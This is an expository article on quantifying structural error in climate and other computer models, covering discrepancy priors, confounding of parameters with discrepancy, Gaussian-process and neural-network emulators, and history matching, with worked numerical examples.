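Rougier's example is today's sea-surface temperature near the Azores. At its best setting, a climate model would probably come within 10 °C of the right answer but probably not within 1 °C, so a scientist might choose a standard deviation of 2 °C for the error. By the three-sigma rule, at least 95 per cent of any single-peaked distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean, so this choice implies a probability of at least 95 per cent that the error is no more than 6 °C. If the distribution is Gaussian, the 95 per cent limit is about 4 °C. Rougier admits that this reasoning is crude, but considers it less crude than setting the discrepancy to zero.

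Another scientist might prefer 1.5 °C. Rougier suggests first checking whether the difference affects the forecast. If measurement error is negligible, a setting that misses the observed temperature by 4 °C has 14 per cent of the likelihood of a perfect match under the first scientist's figure, but only 3 per cent under the second's. This matters if settings with large misses also predict unusual warming. In that case, the observations may support one figure over the other, or the scientists can use simulated data to find out which new measurements would best distinguish between them. Rougier warns that the evidence may still not clearly favour either figure.

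Correlations are harder to judge because there are so many of them. Monthly pressures at 20 oil wells over three years make 720 quantities, with about 260,000 variances and covariances. Craig and colleagues' covariance function reduces these to four parameters. σ₁ and θ₁ describe the error common to all the wells, and σ₂ and θ₂ describe the error specific to each well.

Suppose the error common to all wells has a standard deviation σ₁ of 3 bar, and the error peculiar to each well has a standard deviation σ₂ of 4 bar. The discrepancy at any one well then has a standard deviation of 5 bar, and the discrepancies at two wells at the same moment have a correlation of 9/25, or 0.36. The θs determine how long errors last. With time in months, a θ₁ of 0.01 means that the common error has a correlation of 0.37 with its own value ten months earlier. If θ₂ is 0.04, the correlation for the error peculiar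 to a well falls to 0.37 after five months.

According to Rougier, Craig and colleagues chose this form after talking to the reservoir engineers and analysing the output of a coarser, faster version of the model. Statisticians can also simulate random examples of the discrepancy from such a function and plot them by well and time. The engineers can then adjust the four numbers if the curves look wrong, since they may recognise an unrealistic pressure curve even if they have no opinion about θ₁.

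mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of expert assessment, part of the documentation for a statistical software package, recommends thinking about how the model could be improved. If a proposed improvement would change pressures throughout the reservoir, for example, the discrepancy needs a common term. This is a sensible way to organise what experts know, but it doesn't stop them from being overconfident about the sizes.

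### Experimenting on the model

Modellers know about some of their simplifications, such as a coarse grid or a quantity held constant that really varies over time. They can measure part of the structural error by running the model a few times without those simplifications. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) calls the error that such experiments can measure internal discrepancy, and the rest external discrepancy.

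For a parameter setting x, the modellers make k altered runs. They might use a finer grid, vary the starting conditions, let a constant drift or add a little random noise at each time step. If f(x) is the original output and f(x, dᵢ) is the output with alteration dᵢ, the estimated bias is

B(x) = f(x) − (1/k) Σ f(x, dᵢ).

The variance of the altered runs around their own average measures how uncertain the effect of the simplifications is. The modellers then repeat the experiment at other settings. They don't need to adopt the altered model, which may be too slow for everyday use or too complex to fit to observations.

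Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated the method on a model of predators and prey. The number of prey, f₁, and the number of predators, f₂, change according to

df₁/dt = x₁f₁ − x₂f₁f₂ and df₂/dt = x₂f₁f₂ − x₃f₂,

where the three parameters control how fast the prey breed, how often the species meet and how fast the predators die. For the "real" populations, the team used a more complex simulation that included chance events and let the rates drift over time. It also started with 1,910 prey and 710 predators, while the model started with 2,000 and 800. No parameter setting could reproduce these data exactly.

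The team ran the model at 750 settings and kept the 60 that roughly matched the first population peak, cautiously allowing 15 per cent for discrepancy. At one of these settings they made 200 altered runs, with random starting populations and slowly oscillating rates. The starting populations caused most of the internal discrepancy early on, while the changing rates sometimes mattered more later. Even with a further 2 per cent for external discrepancy, the total was well below 15 per cent. The total also varied considerably among the 60 settings, so a single average would have been misleading.

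These experiments also reveal correlations between errors, which experts find hard to judge. In the altered runs, errors at the first population peak were correlated with errors at the second. Goldstein and colleagues used this correlation and the observed first peak to correct their forecasts of the second. The corrected forecasts were narrower and closer to the actual outcome.

The test was favourable, though, because the team altered two features that they knew were different in the "real" system, but gave the drift a different shape. Climate modellers don't have that knowledge. Even with it, the team was a little too confident in judging how much to vary the starting populations, because the real ones were 2.25 standard deviations from the model's.

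A finer version of a model also shares many of the original's errors. Grid boxes 50 km wide are still far too large to resolve a cumulus cloud, so comparing them with boxes 100 km wide reveals little about faults in the cloud scheme. Models from other institutions differ in more ways, though they too have errors in common. The Met Office used such models to estimate the discrepancy for the UK Climate Projections.

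### When no single setting is best

Both expert judgement and model experiments usually describe the error that remains at the best input. Critics object that an imperfect model may not have one, because different outputs, such as pressure and salinity, can favour different settings. Rougier's reply is to let the discrepancy depend on the parameters:

y = g(x*) + Q(x*)ᵀε*.

The scientist chooses the matrix Q(x), which scales the errors at setting x. One setting can have a large discrepancy for salinity and a small one for pressure, while another has the reverse. If there is only one output, Q(x) is a number that stretches or shrinks the error.

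Trusting the model less at extreme settings can increase their weight relative to central ones, which may seem odd. Suppose a scientist sets the standard deviation of the discrepancy to 2 °C at central settings and 4 °C at extreme ones. If a central and an extreme setting both miss an observation by 1 °C, the central one's likelihood is 1.8 times as high. If both miss by 4 °C, the extreme one's likelihood is 2.2 times as high, because the scientist already expected large errors there and a poor match is therefore weaker evidence against it.

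Rougier's formula still assumes that a single setting can be identified as x*. Goldstein and Rougier (2004), in *Probabilistic Formulations for Transferring Inferences from Mathematical Models to Physical Systems*, had already examined what that could mean. They distinguished inputs that scientists can measure independently of the model, such as the heat capacity of seawater, from tuning inputs, which have a meaning only inside the model.

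The viscosity of water in ocean models shows how measurable inputs and tuning inputs can become mixed up. Physicists can measure the viscosity accurately, but ocean models need values orders of magnitude larger, because their grids are too coarse to resolve the turbulence that carries heat and water. In the four-compartment Atlantic model described earlier, Goldstein and Rougier count five measurable inputs, five tuning inputs and eight that are hard to classify, including the depths of the compartments.

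If a tuning input has no true value, a probability distribution for that value has no clear meaning. Treating every input as just a setting to adjust is worse, because a good fit to past data then gives no reason to trust the forecast, since a sufficiently complicated polynomial can also fit the past perfectly. Goldstein and Rougier thought that the climateprediction.net approach mixed the two views, because it drew inputs from a distribution of beliefs about their true values but then weighted runs by fit alone. They also criticised their own earlier papers for treating tuning inputs as if they had true values.

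### Imagining a better model

Goldstein and Rougier's solution was to imagine a model, f*, that includes all the improvements the scientists can think of, so they have no further opinions about the pattern of its errors. Its best input is the actual physical value. Runs of the existing model, f, provide information about f*, which provides information about the climate. In a 2009 paper, Goldstein and Rougier called this approach reified modelling, from "reify", to treat an abstract idea as if it were real.

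The approach removes a contradiction in the simpler method. In *Bayes linear graphical models and computer simulators for complex physical system*, Goldstein considers a case in which last year's main model is now used as a fast approximation to a new one. Last year, the statisticians assumed that the old model's error was independent of its output. This year they assume the same of the new model, and also that the old model adds no information once they have the new model's best run. Goldstein points out that these assumptions together place unreasonable constraints on the real system.

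Let u and v be the outputs of the old and new models at their best inputs, and let y be the real value. The assumptions make both y − u and y − v uncorrelated with u, so their difference, v − u, must be too. But suppose the modellers think the old model exaggerates every response by a quarter, so that v is about 0.8u. Then v − u is about −0.2u, which is almost perfectly negatively correlated with u. The assumptions therefore rule out correcting a proportional exaggeration, which is an ordinary way to improve a model.

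Goldstein and colleagues explain how to describe an imaginary, better model that nobody can run. If the existing model's output is roughly a + bx, where x is a parameter, the imaginary model's output might be a* + b*x, where a* and b* are uncertain but probably close to a and b. The usual discrepancy term lets a* vary but keeps the slope fixed at b, which assumes that a better model would respond to the parameter in exactly the same way.

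For example, if x runs from −1 to 1, and a* and b* are independent with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 °C, the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C at the centre of the range and 0.36 °C at the edges. The discrepancy depends on x without anyone having to specify that separately. Every run also helps to establish the slope b, and therefore b*. Under the best-input assumption, the other runs would be irrelevant to anyone who already knew x* and f(x*).

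In their 2009 paper, Goldstein and Rougier imagined adding a compartment to the Atlantic model to represent some of the missing circulation, and assessed how this would affect the other compartments. They argue that an expert can more easily compare the four-compartment model with one that has many compartments, and that larger model with the ocean, than compare the four-compartment model with the ocean directly. That seems right, but the expert still has to supply the numbers, and the imagined model can include only improvements that someone has thought of.

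### Why observations cannot settle the matter

It would be convenient to estimate the discrepancy from observations instead. Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed why this fails in *Learning about physical parameters*, using an example that they called the simple machine. The machine turns an amount of effort x into work. The model assumes that

work = βx,

where β is the machine's efficiency when friction is negligible. The true value of β is 0.65. Friction wastes a growing share of the effort, so the real output is

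work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

At an effort of 2, the real machine produces 0.59 units of work per unit of effort, and at an effort of 6 it produces 0.50. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the following estimates of β, with their standard deviations, from an analysis that ignores the discrepancy:

| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
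| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

More data reduce the uncertainty in the estimate without bringing it closer to the true value. With 91 observations at efforts from 2 to 6, the estimate is 17 standard deviations below the true value of 0.65. The estimate also depends on the range of efforts observed, because each straight line fits the machine's average efficiency over that range.

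O'Hagan's other example is an object that warms up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium does. The model has two parameters, and its curve is slightly the wrong shape. From 91 observations of the early warming, the analysis predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 ± 1.6 at time 5.0. The real peak is 12.2 at time 2.2. Observations that cover the peak give 11.85 ± 0.08, which is much closer but still four standard deviations off.

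One approach is to add a discrepancy term and let the data determine it. Kennedy and O'Hagan represented the discrepancy by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, with a mean of zero and few assumptions about its shape. For the simple machine, this makes the distribution for β much wider, but O'Hagan reports that it still misses the true value. Extra data no longer make the distribution worse, but they don't improve it either.

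The reason is that every value of β can fit the machine perfectly with some discrepancy. The table compares the true value with 0.55:

| Effort | Real work | Discrepancy if β = 0.65 | Discrepancy if β = 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.03 | +0.07 |
| 2 | 1.18 | −0.12 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 2.17 | −0.43 | −0.03 |
| 20 | 6.50 | −6.50 | −4.50 |

Even unlimited, perfect observations at efforts up to 4 would reveal only the second column, not which of the other two is right. Statisticians call the parameter and the discrepancy confounded. The choice between those two columns therefore depends on the prior, and a prior centred on zero favours the small discrepancies that go with 0.55.

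Confounding does little harm to predictions within the range of the data. At an effort of 1.5, the model and the discrepancy together predict the real work well, and the prediction improves with more observations, regardless of how much each contributes. Outside the range, the data provide almost no information about the discrepancy, so the prediction gradually returns to that of the model alone. O'Hagan found that with observations up to an effort of 4, the prediction was still acceptable at 6, but it gets worse further out.

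At an effort of 20, a model with β = 0.55 predicts 11 units of work, but the real figure is 6.5. Using the true value of β gives 13, which is even further off. To extrapolate, a forecaster therefore needs to know how the discrepancy behaves outside the observed range, as well as the right parameters. Climate forecasters face this problem because they have to predict a warmer climate than the one observed.

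Oil companies face a similar risk. *Bayesian-Style History Matching*, an article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, shows that fitting realistic but inaccurate reservoir models to large amounts of field data can make forecasts overconfident.

### What extra information can do

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's own remedy was to put more knowledge into the prior. They required the machine's discrepancy to be zero at zero effort, with zero slope there, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. These conditions assume that friction causes no loss when the machine is barely working and a growing loss after that. The zero-slope condition accounts for much of the correction, because β = 0.55 would need a discrepancy that rises at first.

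*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) confirms that this prior performs well on the simple machine, but argues that people rarely know such exact facts about slopes. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) draws the stronger conclusion from Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's work that the only way to reduce the bias is to know the form of the discrepancy in advance.

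Some statisticians avoid the confounding by redefining the parameter. In L₂ calibration, the target is the value that minimises the average squared difference between the model and reality, which data can determine precisely. For the simple machine at efforts from 0.1 to 4, this value is 0.565, the figure that O'Hagan obtained with unlimited data. The definition suits someone who wants the best-fitting line, but 0.565 isn't the machine's efficiency without friction. *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration* (2014), which also makes the parameter identifiable, acknowledges that its method isn't generally designed to find true physical values. It adds that successful extrapolation needs accurate prior information about both the parameters and the discrepancy.

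*Physical Parameter Calibration* requires weaker prior knowledge. It splits the discrepancy into the error that remains at the true parameter value and the error caused by using a different value. The user then specifies the total of the first error over some range. This single number is easier to supply than several slopes, but the estimate depends on its accuracy. For the simple machine, assuming a total of zero between efforts of 0.2 and 4 gives a β of about 0.57. Assuming a total of zero between 0.2 and 1, where there is little friction, gives about 0.63. Using the correct total for the wider range, −0.6035, gives 0.65.

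*Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical uncertainties* (2025) uses only qualitative knowledge of a theory's errors. Nuclear TALENT's textbook chapter *Introduction to discrepancy models* also does this, basing the discrepancy on where the theory is more or less reliable. For example, an engineer might know only that friction matters less at low effort. The engineer could express this with a discrepancy whose variance is small at low effort and larger at high effort, which would give the low-effort observations more weight in estimating β. Climate scientists could do something similar if they knew in which conditions their parameterisations worked best.

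Researchers disagree on how much to assume about the discrepancy. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) still recommends leaving it "form free" before calibration. This is reasonable for predictions within the range of the data, where many still regard Kennedy and O'Hagan's method as the gold standard, according to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026). The review also warns that the prior for the discrepancy can keep affecting the parameter estimates however much data researchers collect. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) extends the 2022 method to discrepancies that don't split neatly into two parts. One of its examples tests whether a physically meaningful parameter improves predictions outside the range of the data, but only up to one unit beyond each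 end of a one-unit range.

Wilkinson, Vrettas and colleagues, in *Quantifying simulator discrepancy in discrete-time dynamical simulators*, learn the discrepancy from many short forecasts. They write the state of a system at the next time step as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) + δ(xₜ, uₜ),

where x is now the state of the system, u stands for outside influences such as rainfall, and δ is the model's error over one step. One of their examples is a falling object in a model with the wrong air resistance. The error is small at low speeds and large at high ones, and a δ that depends on speed can represent this. They also applied the method to a model of rainfall and river flow in an Australian catchment.

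A long record contains many single steps, so this method provides far more errors to analyze than one that treats the whole record as a single forecast. It avoids confounding by assuming that the parameters are already fixed. Like the other methods, it needs further assumptions about states the system has never been in.

Goldstein and colleagues argue that confounding is not a problem in their approach, because they assess each source of uncertainty separately instead of estimating it from the same observations. This is true of the internal discrepancy, which their experiments measure without observations. The external discrepancy still depends on judgement. In the predator–prey example it was a nominal 2 per cent, and for a climate model it would have to cover every process that the modellers don't know how to add.

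## Predicting the output of model runs that were never made

A scientist who has settled on a discrepancy still needs the model's output at every plausible parameter setting to calculate a forecast. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2015), in *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections*, describe how the Met Office faced this problem when preparing the UK Climate Projections. It had to average over 31 parameters and had 280 runs of HadSM3. Trying every combination of just a low and a high value for each parameter would take 2³¹ runs, or over two billion. Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, put the usual limit for a climate model at a few hundred runs.

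Statisticians predict the missing runs with an emulator, a fast statistical model that they train on the available runs and then use in place of the climate model. The adding-up formula that failed in 2005 was a crude emulator. According to O'Hagan, a good emulator should return the model's output with no uncertainty at any setting where the model has already run, and give a plausible value with a realistic standard deviation at any other setting.

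O'Hagan uses a very simple model, f(x) = x + 3 sin(x/2), to show how an emulator reduces the number of runs needed. The model's uncertain input has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and its true average output is 5.966. An emulator trained on three runs gives 5.958, with a standard deviation of 0.051. Random sampling would need about 500 runs to be as precise. The emulator needs fewer because the output is assumed to change smoothly with the input, so each run also provides evidence about the output at nearby settings.

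### A Gaussian process from two runs

Most statisticians in this field use a Gaussian process, the same kind of distribution over smooth curves that Kennedy and O'Hagan used for the discrepancy. *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* (2026) builds its emulators in the usual way, from a trend and a correlated residual. With p parameters and a straight-line trend, the model's output at setting x is

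f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + u(x).

The trend describes the broad effect of each parameter, and the residual u(x) is whatever the trend misses. The residual at a setting is unknown until the model is run there, but if the output is smooth, similar settings should have similar residuals. The statistician therefore gives u a correlation that falls as the settings get further apart. Finally, the statistician conditions on the runs by working out the distribution of f(x) given the known outputs.

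Suppose a model has one parameter, and its output was 2 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1. To keep the arithmetic short, take a constant trend of 3, a standard deviation of 1 for the residual, and a correlation of

exp(−(d/0.5)²)

between settings a distance d apart. The prediction at any setting is the trend plus a weighted sum of the residuals at the runs, which here are −1 and +1. At x = 0.25, the correlation is 0.779 with the run at 0 and 0.105 with the run at 1. The weights come out slightly lower, at 0.777 and 0.091, because the two runs are themselves slightly correlated. The prediction is

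3 + 0.777 × (−1) + 0.091 × (+1) = 2.31,

and the variance is

1 − (0.777 × 0.779 + 0.091 × 0.105) = 0.385,

which gives a standard deviation of 0.62. A third run at x = 0.5, with an output of 3.4, would change the predictions as follows:

| x | Two runs | Three runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 (exact) | 2 (exact) |
| 0.25 | 2.31 ± 0.62 | 2.56 ± 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 ± 0.86 | 3.4 (exact) |
| 0.75 | 3.69 ± 0.62 | 3.94 ± 0.31 |
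| 1 | 4 (exact) | 4 (exact) |
| 1.5 | 3.37 ± 0.93 | 3.31 ± 0.92 |

The third run halves the standard deviation at 0.25 but barely changes it at 1.5, which is outside the range of the runs and where the prediction returns towards the trend. The standard deviations depend on where the runs are, not on their outputs, so a modeller can calculate how much a run would reduce them before making it. A third run at 0.75 instead would reduce the standard deviation at 0.25 only to 0.51.

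### Choosing which settings to run

A run is most informative about nearby settings, so the runs should be well spread out. Choosing settings at random often leaves gaps. If a parameter's range is divided into ten equal intervals and ten values are picked at random, three or four of the intervals will usually be empty. A Latin hypercube design for ten runs divides every parameter's range into ten intervals and uses each interval exactly once. Such a design can still leave runs bunched together, so modellers generate many designs and keep the one whose closest pair of runs is furthest apart. O'Hagan suggests choosing from about 100 designs. *The Parameter Space of Galaxy Formation* (2010) used the best of 2,000 designs for a set of 1,000 runs.

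A regular grid spreads the runs out too, but it wastes many of them if some parameters have little effect. Nine runs on a three-by-three grid include only three values of each parameter, so if one parameter has no effect, only three of the runs are distinct. A Latin hypercube of nine runs would still include nine values of the other parameter. For this reason, *Dynamical modelling of dwarf-spheroidal galaxies using Gaussian-process emulation* (2018) recommends designs that also fill the space when some parameters are ignored.

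Carslaw and colleagues say that 5 to 10 runs per parameter typically produce a useful emulator. The upper figure is an old rule of thumb, which Loeppky, Sacks and Welch support with calculations for Gaussian processes in *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment* (2009). They say the number of runs needed depends on how strongly the output responds to the parameters overall, and on whether a few parameters account for most of the response. Harari and colleagues consider it naive to assume that the number of runs should always grow in proportion to the number of parameters, because ten per parameter tends to be too few for models that are complicated or have many parameters. Climate modellers often have fewer than ten runs per parameter. Yang and colleagues had 100 runs for 34 parameters, or about three per parameter.

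Emulators can work with so few runs because a model's output rarely depends strongly on all its parameters. O'Hagan points out that 200 runs cover 25 dimensions very thinly but fill five dimensions quite well. A Gaussian process can have a separate correlation length for each parameter (the 0.5 in the example above), which the statistician estimates from the runs. A parameter with a very long correlation length hardly affects the output, so the emulator can largely ignore it. This doesn't help if the output depends on, say, the sum of 15 parameters, since all 15 then look equally important.

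Removing the weak parameters, which statisticians call screening, can worsen an emulator's predictions. Yang, Elsaesser and colleagues (2024), in *A simple emulator that enables interpretation of parameter-output relationships*, tested this on 751 runs of ModelE3, a NASA atmosphere model, with 45 parameters. They retrained a neural network on only the 13 parameters that had a clear effect of their own on at least one output. It predicted shallow cumulus cloud as well as before, but its predictions of how much sunlight the planet reflects became consistently worse. Many of the discarded parameters had small effects that added up. But Yang, Semie and colleagues prefer emulators with fewer inputs for estimating parameters, because many inputs can compensate for one another, so that different combinations give nearly the same output.

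Since nobody knows in advance how hard an output will be to predict, it makes sense to add runs in batches and check the emulator after each batch. In the ModelE3 ensemble, predictions of the heat the planet sends to space stopped improving after about 300 training runs, while predictions of the tropical Hadley circulation were still improving between 300 and 400.

### Allowing for chaos

O'Hagan's requirement that an emulator reproduce every run exactly makes sense only if the same parameter settings always give the same output. Runs of a chaotic climate model also differ because of chance variation in the weather, and an emulator that matched every run exactly would include this variation in its estimates of the parameters' effects.

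The usual remedy is to add a noise term, often called a nugget. In the two-run example, if chance variation has a standard deviation of 0.3, the prediction at x = 0 becomes 2.08 ± 0.29 instead of exactly 2, and the standard deviation at 0.25 rises from 0.62 to 0.66. The emulator now predicts the long-run average at each setting. Shin, Kale and Howland (2026), in *Connecting the forward problem to the inverse problem in uncertainty quantification*, use this approach for a weather model's turbulence parameters. Each training run covers a limited time and so contains a different sample of the chaotic variation, which the emulator averages out. Their analysis needed about 100,000 evaluations, but the team ran the weather model only several hundred times.

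Frigg and colleagues object that there may be no well-defined surface to emulate. If every run starts from the same state, the emulator describes only runs from that state. If the starting states vary, each parameter setting has many possible outputs. Treating the starting state as an extra input would add tens of thousands of dimensions, far too many for about 300 runs. They also reject averaging over starting states, because the emulator's target would then not be known exactly even at parameter settings where the model has been run.

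That last objection applies only to emulators that must match every run exactly, and a noise term removes this condition. But the noise must be estimated, usually from repeated runs at some settings, and Frigg and colleagues say the UK projections had too few of these. An average is also a poor summary if different starting states lead to very different climates, such as one in which the Atlantic circulation collapses and one in which it survives.

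### Checking against held-out runs

The standard check is to keep some runs back, train the emulator on the rest and see how well it predicts the ones it hasn't used. A common score is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − mᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the model's output in a held-out run, mᵢ is the emulator's prediction and ȳ is the average of the held-out outputs. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. Even an R² of 0.85 leaves a typical error of 39 per cent of the outputs' standard deviation.

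This score does not use the emulator's stated uncertainty, which needs a separate check. About 95 per cent of the held-out outputs should lie within two of the emulator's standard deviations of its prediction, so with 52 held-out runs, two or three should fall outside. If ten do, the emulator is overconfident. If none do in a much larger test, its stated uncertainty is probably too large.

Yang, Elsaesser and colleagues used R² to test emulators of ModelE3 and of CAM6, an American atmosphere model. For ModelE3 they trained on 611 runs and held back 140, and for CAM6 they trained on 210 and held back 52. They repeated each test with ten random splits. The results for CAM6 varied greatly between splits, and some outputs had a negative R², which means the emulator predicted them less accurately than their average would have.

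Part of the trouble was that many of the outputs were scores based on the squared difference between model and observation, so a value 1 too high and a value 1 too low got the same score. This hides the effect of a parameter that moves the output steadily from too low to too high. When the team removed two extreme runs and emulated global averages instead of scores, the predictions improved noticeably. It is therefore often better to emulate the raw output and calculate the score afterwards.

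### Gaussian processes or neural networks?

The same study compared two kinds of emulator. One sums the mean predictions of many small Gaussian processes, each depending on one, two or three parameters. The other averages four neural networks, which learn a flexible function from parameters to outputs by adjusting many internal weights. Their R² differed by less than 0.05 on 20 of the 33 ModelE3 outputs. Of the rest, the networks did better on 11, by up to 0.32, and the Gaussian processes on two. With only 250 training runs, the two methods were about equal. On CAM6, the Gaussian processes did better on the original outputs and the networks did slightly better on global averages. The networks also slightly outperformed a conventional single Gaussian process on both models.

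The Gaussian processes outperformed the networks by the widest margin in predicting the total amount of ice in the clouds. This output depended mainly on how fast snow falls, a parameter that hardly affected anything else, and the networks had been trained on all 33 outputs at once. When the team trained a network on cloud ice alone, using just the six most important parameters, it reached an R² of 0.86 to 0.93, about as good as the Gaussian processes. The training setup mattered more here than the type of emulator.

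Neural networks have also proved useful in practice. Elsaesser, van Lier-Walqui and colleagues (2025), in *Using machine learning to generate a GISS ModelE calibrated physics ensemble (CPE)*, trained one to predict 36 outputs of ModelE3 from its 45 parameters, and used it to search for settings whose outputs would agree with observations. They then ran ModelE3 itself at those settings in three batches of 100, each closer to satellite observations than the one before. Eos' *Calibrating climate models with machine learning* highlights improvements in shallow cumulus clouds and Amazon rainfall, two longstanding problems. These results are stronger evidence of the network's usefulness than a good R², because the search would have failed if the network had been badly wrong about the promising settings.

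A Bayesian forecast also needs standard deviations, and none of this shows which method gives better ones. Yang, Elsaesser and colleagues scored only the mean predictions, and their Gaussian processes leave out the uncertainty altogether. O'Hagan found in 2004 that neural networks typically allowed for too little uncertainty between runs. Networks have improved greatly since then, but R² can't show whether this fault remains. Gaussian processes still have the advantage of providing a standard deviation with each prediction, and *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) uses one for this purpose.

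### Overconfidence and missed thresholds

A Gaussian process gives realistic standard deviations only if its assumptions about smoothness are right. If the statistician in the two-run example chooses a correlation length of 1 instead of 0.5, the prediction at x = 0.25 moves only from 2.31 to 2.42, but its standard deviation falls from 0.62 to 0.24. If the model's output there is 3.2, the original prediction is off by 1.4 standard deviations, which is unremarkable, and the new one is off by 3.2. Two runs provide almost no evidence about which length is right. A hundred runs in 34 dimensions provide more, but most settings are still far from any run.

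Yang, Elsaesser and colleagues found that changing the correlation lengths had little effect on R². This is only partly reassuring because, as the example suggests, the mean prediction can be stable while the standard deviation is badly wrong. Setting the standard deviation high to be safe can also cause problems. Yang, Semie and colleagues found in controlled experiments that informative observations can look useless when an emulator's stated uncertainty is too large.

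Thresholds are a harder problem. Many models switch from one equation to another at a threshold, and O'Hagan warns that an emulator will smooth out the resulting jumps. Suppose the output is 2 whenever x is below 0.4 and 4 whenever it is above. Runs at 0, 0.5 and 1 would give 2, 4 and 4, and the emulator from the example would predict 2.94 ± 0.31 at x = 0.25. The true output is 2, which is three standard deviations away. Adding the third run has made the prediction less accurate and reduced its stated uncertainty.

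A model's output can jump abruptly, as de Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth found with a small climate model. Held-out runs reveal such a jump only if some of them fall near it, and in a space with dozens of dimensions they may not. Statisticians can fit separate emulators on either side of the jump, but only if they know where it is.

### What a perfect emulator would leave uncertain

Frigg and colleagues' most important objection is that even a perfect emulator would predict the next run of the climate model, not the climate. They add that most emulators are targeted, meaning they predict a chosen quantity, such as global temperature, directly from the parameters, without reproducing the thousands of variables the model uses to calculate it. A targeted emulator inherits every error that affects its output but leaves out the variables that might reveal the error. For example, an emulator trained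 on HadSM3's climate sensitivity could correctly predict that the model would give almost 7 °C at low entrainment, but its user would see no sign that the model's stratosphere was too humid.

This is a good reason not to treat an emulator's standard deviation as the uncertainty of a forecast. It is a weaker objection to emulators themselves, because the Bayesian method represents the model's errors separately, through the discrepancy. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* keeps the sources apart by adding four variances when it compares a prediction with an observation:

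σ² = σ²(emulator) + σ²(observation) + σ²(representation) + σ²(structure).

The representation term accounts for the difference between the quantities being compared, such as a measurement at one place and a model's average over a whole grid box. Suppose the last three terms have standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. With the two-run emulator at x = 0.25, the total standard deviation is 0.83. The third run reduces it to 0.63, but even unlimited runs would reduce it only to 0.55, because those three terms would remain.

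Emulator uncertainty and structural error are separate terms in a formula, but they can be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose that no parameter setting can raise a model's output above 4, and that the observed value is 4.3 with negligible error. The model then has a structural error of at least 0.3. If the emulator predicts 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3 at some setting, the observation is less than two standard deviations away, and the model appears able to match it. Yang, Semie and colleagues therefore distinguish the intrinsic structural error from the part that remains detectable after allowing for uncertainty in the emulator and the observations. Further model runs near that setting would reduce the emulator's uncertainty and reveal the error.

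## Ruling out parameter settings and detecting structural error

Once an emulator can predict a model's output at any parameter setting, modellers can discard the settings whose predicted output differs from observations by more than the stated uncertainties can explain. Statisticians call this history matching. They developed it in the 1990s for oil reservoirs, where engineers look for descriptions of the rock that reproduce a field's past production.

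### Implausibility and the cut-off of 3

For a setting x, let z be the observed value and m(x) the emulator's mean prediction. The implausibility of x is

I(x) = |z − m(x)| / √[σ²(emulator) + σ²(discrepancy) + σ²(observation)].

Suppose the observed global temperature is 14.0 °C and the emulator predicts 15.2 °C. The standard deviations are 0.3 °C for the emulator, 0.5 °C for the discrepancy and 0.1 °C for the observation. The variances add up to 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.35, which gives a combined standard deviation of 0.59 °C. The implausibility is the 1.2 °C difference divided by 0.59 °C, or 2.0.

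Modellers usually discard a setting if its implausibility is above 3, so they would keep this one. *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* bases the cut-off on the three-sigma rule, so a suitable setting has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding it. If the modeller had assumed that the model had no structural error and left out the discrepancy, the denominator would have been 0.32. The implausibility would then have been 3.8, and the modeller would have rejected the setting.

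With several observations, modellers often calculate an implausibility for each and use the largest, so one bad mismatch is enough to reject a setting. The more observations they use, the more likely they are to reject a suitable setting by mistake. If the errors are Gaussian and independent, a suitable setting has an 8 per cent chance of failing at least one of 30 comparisons with a cut-off of 3, and a 75 per cent chance with a cut-off of 2.

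Statisticians describe the surviving settings as "not ruled out yet", because a low implausibility can mean either that the prediction is close to the observation or that the uncertainty is large. If the emulator's standard deviation in the example were 2 °C, even a setting with a predicted temperature of 19 °C would survive, with an implausibility of 2.4.

### Repeated waves of runs

More runs can settle many of these uncertain cases. In each round, called a wave, modellers run the model at new settings spread through the remaining space, train new emulators on the results and repeat the test. The new runs lie closer together, so the emulators become more accurate. In the example, a setting with a predicted temperature of 15.7 °C has an implausibility of 2.9 and is kept. If a second wave gives the same prediction and reduces the emulator's standard deviation to 0.1 °C, the implausibility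 rises to 3.3 and the setting is ruled out.

*Identifying and removing structural biases in climate models with history matching* (Williamson, Blaker and colleagues, 2014) cites a model of galaxy formation that researchers had thought could not match their observations at any parameter setting. After five waves of 1,000 runs each, Ian Vernon and colleagues had found hundreds that matched them.

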